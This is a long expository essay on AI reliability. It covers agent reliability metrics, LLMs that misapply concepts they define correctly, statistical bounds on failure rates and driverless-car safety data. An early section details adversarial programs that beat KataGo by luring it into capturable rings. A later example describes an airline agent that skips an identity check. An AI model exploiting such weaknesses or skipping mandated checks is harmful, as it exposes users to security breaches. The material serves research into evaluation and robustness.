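Similar weaknesses exist outside images. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe an experiment by another group in which adding two carefully chosen moves to a position made KataGo play badly when it searched only briefly. A longer search by KataGo showed that the two moves had little effect on who was winning. Wang and colleagues object that the test was unrealistic because it presented KataGo with a bad move that KataGo had supposedly just played. They therefore looked for weaknesses that an opponent could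 exploit in an ordinary game.

### Superhuman players with large gaps

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program then searches through possible continuations.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a move would take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

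The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. So the weakness does not depend on a special sequence of moves.

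KataGo's developer gives a plausible cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempted repairs. Such rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well, and what it has learned about ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over. He also explains another weakness, involving a rule against repeating earlier positions. The exact version of that rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and where it does, the network's predictions don't change with the version. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the positions where it could safely ignore the rule. If so, it learned a shortcut, much as the scan model did with the marker.

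*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added positions with such rings to its training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo then trained against them. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can more easily relate distant parts of the board, in case the older type was to blame.

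| Repair | Games won by the original adversary | Games won by a newly trained adversary, against very deep search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding ring positions to training | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

With less search, new adversaries won up to 92% of games against the first repair and up to 90% against the second. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not protect it from the next.

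A mixed design, which alternates the two types of network layer, did somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. That result comes from 24 existing games, and the repairs in the table had also appeared to work against existing attacks. It is unknown whether the mixed design would resist a new adversary.

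The Go results show that a system with high average skill can still have large, simple gaps. They are much weaker evidence of how often those gaps will cause errors, because adversaries search for gaps and patients do not. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. It had caused almost no trouble in ordinary play. A random sample of the hospital's own scans therefore remains a fair test of how much a gap matters there, unless somebody could profit from fooling the model, say by altering images in an insurance claim.

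### Right definitions, wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines models that state a concept correctly and then misapply it. The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

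An interpretation of a concept is a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a keystone if, among the interpretations people actually hold, only the correct one yields correct answers to all of them. A person who passes must therefore have the correct interpretation, but a model that passes may have one that no person would hold, which agrees with the correct one on the keystone questions and differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting wrong answers "potemkins", after the sham villages.

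They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Where a model had defined the concept correctly, it then got about 27% of questions wrong when it had to say whether something was an example, with 50% expected from guessing. It failed 40% of the time when it had to produce an example under given constraints, and 40% of the time when it had to edit one. (The published rate for the first task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it, so that 1 would mean guessing.)

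The critical post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* replies that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. This is a good objection because the study had no human control group. It supported its claim about people only with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. Still, the post's author doubts people would fail as often as the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone that required correct answers to several practical questions as well as the definition. Performance on further questions improved only modestly, so memorised definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

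The study compared some models that reason at length with others that don't, with mixed results. In one test, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether that example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. In the main test, however, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. It is evidently easier to train models to be self-consistent than to use concepts correctly. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones.

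Nobody has established the cause. Frequency in the training data could be part of it, since textbooks and websites often define haiku but seldom discuss whether a particular poem is one.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

Firestone argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a difference in performance doesn't prove a difference in underlying ability if the two parties worked under different conditions. Somebody who fails an eye test in the dark may have perfect eyesight. Many comparisons between people and models are open to this objection. The people in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments saw each image for a fifth of a second, a limit that doesn't constrain a network. A language model that has to decode a cipher without running code is at a disadvantage that its users can easily remove.

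The attacker's advantages in the Go experiments only partly explain KataGo's losses. The adversary could play as many games as it liked against an opponent that never learned from them, and could consult that opponent's network while choosing its moves. No human professional has had to face such an adversary, which might find gaps in their play too. But novices can learn to defend against the ring after a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many examples. The expert who beat KataGo also played under normal conditions.

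The fairness of the comparison matters less to the hospital than to a psychologist, who wants to know whether the model could recognise the bleed under better conditions. The hospital needs to know whether the model will recognise it under the conditions in the clinic. If the comparison is unfair, the hospital still has a reason to improve those conditions, for instance by giving the model the patient's earlier scans if doctors have them.

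Another reply is that larger and better-trained models stop making the known errors, and much of the evidence supports this. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as solved once a model reaches 80%, and finds that nearly all the unsolved ones are recent. It also finds that scores often drop when researchers introduce a harder test of the same skill. The drop may only reflect harder questions, but the earlier questions may also have leaked into the training data and inflated the earlier scores.

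Developers can work on a failure once somebody has published it, so its disappearance is weak evidence about undiscovered failures. The strongest evidence for this reply would be a model that does well on unfamiliar variants at the first attempt. By that standard, o1-preview made real progress on rare tasks, since its accuracy fell only on the harder versions, while the repaired Go programs made much less progress.

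### What more data would remove

More data removes a wrong rule only if enough of the new cases contradict it. If the vendor doubles its collection from the same two sites, the marker still predicts 97% of the labels. The number of contradicting scans rises from 30 to 60, and a very large collection might contain enough of them for the model to learn to recognize the bleeds as well. If the marker had predicted every label, no number of further scans from those sites would help. Collecting emergency scans without urgent findings and clinic scans with them would be far more efficient.

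Testing for underspecification requires cases on which equally good models disagree. The vendor could run its ten copies on unlabelled scans and pay a radiologist to label only the ones on which the copies disagree. This method would not expose a shortcut that all ten had learned.

Training on more examples of a rare task should reduce the errors that come from its rarity. A model's bias towards probable answers is harder to remove this way, because some correct answers will always be less common than others. Developers can train a model on altered images to make it less sensitive to small changes, but they can't assume that it will then withstand alterations it has not seen.

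In Go, training against any one known attack took little computing, and both research teams think that enough such training might eventually make KataGo secure. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. A hospital can likewise ask its vendor to add scans of a kind of bleed that the model misses, but only once someone has discovered that weakness.

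## Reliability as a property separate from accuracy

Suppose that two systems attempt the same 100 tasks and both get 80% right. The steady system always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. The erratic system has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. A single run of the test can't tell them apart, but repeated runs can:

| Over five runs of each task | Steady system | Erratic system |
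| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of solving a task all five times | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of solving a task at least once | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If a system has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of five independent attempts, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding on all five. Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the system's success rate on each task. A task that the system always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. Because a system that fails every task also gets a perfect score, outcome consistency means little without accuracy.

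Which system is better depends on the job. The steady system's owner can find the 20 tasks it fails and give them to a person. That isn't possible with the erratic system, but its owner can run it again whenever a wrong result is easy to recognise.

Real agents fall in between. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only sometimes. Yet the standard deviation of its overall quality score between runs was only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Changes on individual scenarios largely cancelled out, so a stable average is poor evidence that a system will perform consistently on each task.

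With only five runs per task, an erratic system looks steadier than it is, because it will solve many tasks all five times by luck. Its measured consistency will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed server or an account without credit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes those runs before measuring how much the results vary.

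If the hospital's scan model is an ordinary image classifier, it should give the same answer every time it processes the same file. But the answer may change if a technician repeats the scan and the patient has moved slightly. So the hospital should test whether the model's answers are consistent across repeat scans of the same patient, as well as across repeat runs on the same image.

### Four dimensions

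Rabanser and colleagues looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields require of a system besides good average performance. They arrived at four dimensions and defined measures for each, all between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What it concerns | Main formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Average of (2p − 1)² for outcomes, with separate measures for actions and cost |
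| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence shows when the agent will fail | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where success is 1 and failure is 0 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

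Consistency is the average of three parts: whether an agent gets the same outcomes across runs, whether it takes the same types of action in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that costs fifty times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for even if it always succeeds. More consistency isn't always better, though. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

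The robustness ratio measures the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps, so a less accurate agent can score higher. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% accuracy when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75, while one that drops from 20% to 18% scores 0.9.

An agent scores higher on predictability when it is confident in its successes and doubtful in its failures. If an agent is 90% confident and fails, it contributes a squared error of 0.81 to the average, compared with 0.01 if it succeeds. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

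The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, not a probability of failure. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for general AI agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no known mix of tasks and no fixed set of conditions. They offer their measures as a working substitute. The hospital therefore could not work out from an overall score of 0.8 how many urgent patients an agent will send home.

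### What fifteen models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers by changing bookings or paying refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

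Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in models that had a setting for it. They also wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They made some calls to outside software fail and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

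The newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little in two years. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The dimensions also moved differently:

- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
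- Most models coped well with software faults and changed formats. Paraphrases caused much more trouble for some models, mainly on GAIA.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The good result on software faults is weaker than it looks. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls would end in an error the agent itself had to handle.

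The weak trend in consistency may also be partly a product of the formula. If a system's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². A model that solves 10% of tasks must score at least 0.64, because it fails so regularly, while a model that solves 50% can score as low as 0. So a model could become much more accurate while its consistency score falls. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some models are more consistent on hard tasks because they reliably fail them.

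The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers two benchmarks, and a single task on τ-bench accounts for almost four percentage points. On each benchmark, the model was connected to its tools in only one way, and another might have given different results. Turning off randomness may have made some agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is credible for these tasks, but the size of the lag could easily differ elsewhere.

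### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score because averaging hides rare disasters. They weight a minor violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and the most severe at 1. An agent that commits the most severe kind in one task out of 100 therefore scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 on safety. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, a 0.01 rise in robustness from slightly better handling of typos would cancel out that loss, even if the violation had killed a patient.

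The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 of 100 tasks also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. If the scan model's only violations were releases of urgent patients, each with a weight of 1, it would score 0.999 at the hospital's limit and 0.995 at five times the limit. The hospital therefore needs to count those releases directly.

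*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies this reasoning to every measure. It adopts most of the measures from Rabanser and colleagues without combining them, and calls for setting a minimum acceptable result for each before testing begins. This is a better model for a certificate than a single score, because strength in one area can't make up for a failure in another.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

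The steady and erratic systems have the same error rate but call for different remedies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how far a model resembles one or the other. They put the same question to a fixed model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

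If a system either passes or fails a task, with success rate p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The steady system's error of 0.20 is all bias. The erratic system has the same total error, but 0.04 of it is bias² and 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams and other tasks, including fixing real software. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

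Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Long reasoning may not cause the erratic errors, however, since a model may reason for longer on attempts where its uncertainty is already high. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model.

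Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, total error halves but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

A study of mortgage applications seems to point the other way. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 47 questions that loan officers ask about applicants' finances. The researchers made two sets of documents for each question and answer, then checked whether a model that failed the first version also failed the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the second version 76.0% of the time after failing the first, but only 7.1% of the time after getting the first right, a ratio of 10.7. The other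 models' ratios ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion, because chance errors also produce a high ratio if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model fails at random, 80% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. It would fail the second version of a question 68% of the time after failing the first, and 10% of the time after getting the first right. GPT-5.5's actual figures were 67.2% and 9.9%. The study shows that errors concentrate on certain questions, but not whether they come from a fixed misunderstanding or from a high risk of failure on difficult questions.

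Another of its experiments gives clearer evidence of a repeated error. The researchers added a deposit from a named person to a bank statement and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Four of the models flagged the deposit in all 120 tests with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. With English names, the seven models flagged it in 15.7% of tests on average. Asking those four models again would not protect an applicant from the error.

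The two studies are compatible, because the mortgage prompts told the models not to think out loud, and Hägele and colleagues found the least variance when models reasoned briefly. Neither study shows which pattern will dominate in another job, so buyers have to test for it by running their own tasks repeatedly.

### Retries and votes

Retrying helps when errors vary and there is a way to tell a success from a failure. A programmer can let the erratic system try again until its code passes the tests, and five attempts will almost always be enough. Without such a check, the owner can't tell which of the five results to use. Retrying doesn't help the steady system in either case.

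Voting needs no check, only repeated answers to the same question. If the owner asks the erratic system a yes-or-no question five times and takes the majority answer, it will be right 94% of the time instead of 80%. But voting only strengthens whichever answer is more common, so on a question that a system gets right 20% of the time, the majority of five will be right only 6% of the time. Voting would raise the invented mortgage model's accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.4%, because the gains on easy questions and the losses on hard ones almost cancel out.

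Averaging a model's answers also reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same.

Agreement between runs can mislead an owner who can't check the answers. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, reports the share of cases on which all of a system's attempts reach the same verdict, right or wrong. The steady system would score 100% on this measure even though it always gets the 20 tasks wrong. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to refer a case to a doctor, but a patient shouldn't be released just because the runs agree.

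Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over attempts is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because the situation usually can't be reset. A hospital can collect five opinions before releasing a patient, but it can't repeat the release and keep the best result.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, a task of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ:

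| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents can do better than this if they notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, which raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

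The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. The tasks mostly involve software.

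On an earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long as the 80% horizon, but it would be only about three times as long if the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work. Differences between tasks probably explain much of the difference between these ratios, since some short tasks may be hard for the model and some long ones easy.

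Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the more recent Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. The gap between the two horizons may have narrowed, but the measurements are too uncertain to be sure. METR (2026) acknowledges that its tests contain relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

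Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean anyone can hand over 16 hours of work and expect it to be finished. By a rough calculation, if the curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons held at higher success rates, its horizon would be about 10 minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%. Nobody has measured either figure, and at such rates a few faulty test tasks could change the result.

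Even an 80% horizon doesn't distinguish consistent systems from erratic ones. A model could reach 80% on four-hour tasks by solving the same 80% of them every time or by solving each one 80% of the time. Success may also be lower outside a benchmark. Naam estimates from company data that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. These tasks and their timings differ from METR's, so the figures don't show that METR's measurements are wrong.

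### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways.

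Reliability is only partly separate from accuracy. The lower limit on outcome consistency rises with accuracy, so a model that solves 99% of tasks must score at least 0.96 on consistency. Measuring consistency therefore adds little on tasks that models have nearly mastered. Capability and reliability also share some causes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

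But Rabanser and colleagues concede too much in another respect. A perfect score on a benchmark makes a model consistent only on that benchmark. The model could still fail when a user rephrases a request, so they measure robustness separately. It could also complete every task while breaking rules. In one of their examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller happens to be the account holder, so a test that looks only at the final booking would record a success, but skipping the check could let a stranger into the account.

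Accuracy alone would be enough for the hospital only if the model were at least 99.9% accurate on the hospital's own patients. The model would then stay within the limit even if every error it made was to release an urgent patient. At 97%, the hospital has to find out which errors the model makes and whether they recur.

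## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

The hospital wants to show that its model releases an urgent patient no more than once in 1,000 scans. The simplest test is to run the model on a random sample of scans and accept it only if it releases no urgent patients.

### The zero-failure bound

If a model fails on a share p of scans, it gets through one scan without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent scans with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants a model at the limit to pass by luck at most one time in 20. So it needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives:

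n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the hospital needs 2,995 scans without a serious failure. When p is small, the formula is almost exactly 3/p, so a claim ten times as strict needs ten times as many cases.

The hospital can also allow for some failures if it tests more scans:

| Serious failures allowed | Scans needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.6 per 1,000 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1 per 1,000 |
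| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 17% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 22% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 27% | 97% |

A model with a true failure rate of 0.6 per 1,000, as in the earlier outpatient example, is within the limit but would fail the zero-failure test five times in six. To pass reliably, a vendor needs a model several times better than the claim, or a much larger test.

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 scans. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit can then pass either with no failures in the planned test or with only one in the extended test, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

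### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries set much stricter limits. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, puts the tolerated failure rate for the most critical systems at roughly one in a billion hours for aircraft and one in 100 million hours for cars. Even at the aviation rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

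By the zero-failure bound, a claim of one failure in a billion hours needs 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One machine would take about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines would take 34. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid this much testing and rejected both.

The first is to extrapolate from debugging. Engineers test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a program's failure probability was 0.98 per input after the first fix and about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation standard. But bugs that rarely cause failures take a long time to find, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

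Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

The other way is redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli put the risk without independence anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100 per hour. The only direct way to find out is to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

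Experiments give little reason to assume independence. Butler and Finelli describe one in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini add that even versions written by teams with no contact will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. This may partly explain the errors that AI models shared in the comparisons above.

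Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. They start from an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer's probability of getting through another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds on another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need a billion hours of testing without a failure.

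An important exception to these arguments is a system that engineers can test much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli show that a system which receives one input a day, and which engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aviation standard. The scan model is closer to this system than to an autopilot. At one second per scan, a computer could run it on 3 million scans in five weeks, enough to support a claim of one failure in a million. The hospital would be limited by the number of scans it had, and by the number of radiologists available to establish which patients were really urgent, rather than by computing time.

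In their later article *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt now concerns whether the simulation is faithful and whether the procedure for judging the answers is correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as some readers had assumed. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

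### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to collect such evidence for an AI system. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far they would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound then gives:

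n ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

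EVwire reports Waymo's claim that its commercial service had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026 and was adding over 4 million each week. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. That total doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because their calculation requires that there were no deaths and that the cars stayed the same throughout. The public had also started riding in the cars before the fleet had driven that far.

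Researchers meanwhile compare outcomes more common than deaths. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and divides the crashes into eleven types. The human baseline combines police-reported crashes with state records of miles driven. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

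The study can't establish much about deaths. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would result in about 0.6 deaths on average, so even a record with no deaths would rule out only rates above about five times the human rate.

#### Choosing the outcome and the baseline

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made a more recent comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles than over 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

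The overall figure comes from 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. That is enough crashes to put the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%, if chance is the only source of error. Death counts could not give an estimate this precise.

But the count also depends on judgement. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, while companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The IIHS researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, and kept 22% of the 736 eligible reports from all companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, applied a language model and written criteria to the same kind of reports, and put the share at 27% with borderline cases included. If the number of Waymo's driverless crashes counted rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 60%.

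Counting injuries takes less judgement, but many driverless cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. In Jang's data, somebody was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raised the driverless figure to 44%. IIHS's finding of 81% fewer injury crashes therefore partly reflects empty seats. Tow counts are misleading too, because companies tow cars that can't restart their automation even if the damage is slight.

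The human baseline could be all drivers, sober drivers or drivers of new cars, and the right choice depends on the question. IIHS used all drivers, including impaired and drowsy ones, which is reasonable for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace ordinary traffic. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's bodily-injury claims in that study were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of drivers of the newest cars, so the choice of baseline made little difference.

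Comparisons using different methods and baselines all show fewer crashes for Waymo, which is good evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers in these cities. This evidence doesn't cover the other companies in IIHS's data, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

### How the calculation breaks

The zero-failure bound assumes that every case is an independent draw, every outcome is labelled correctly, and the system stays the same.

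Suppose the hospital's 2,995 scans come from 599 patients with five scans each. If the model handles one scan of a patient correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so they add less information than scans of different patients would. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scans per patient and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,995 scans provide about as much information as 998 independent ones. A perfect result would then support a failure-rate limit no lower than 3 in 1,000.

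Dependence can also make a trend look firmer than it is. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the disengagements of self-driving cars in California to see whether each company's rate was falling. Their model assumes that the count for a company in month t follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, with this mean:

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile as time passes. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, with a standard error of 0.011. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but Waymo's monthly counts had 2.03 times that variance. This is called overdispersion, and it can arise when disengagements cluster or a company changes its routes.

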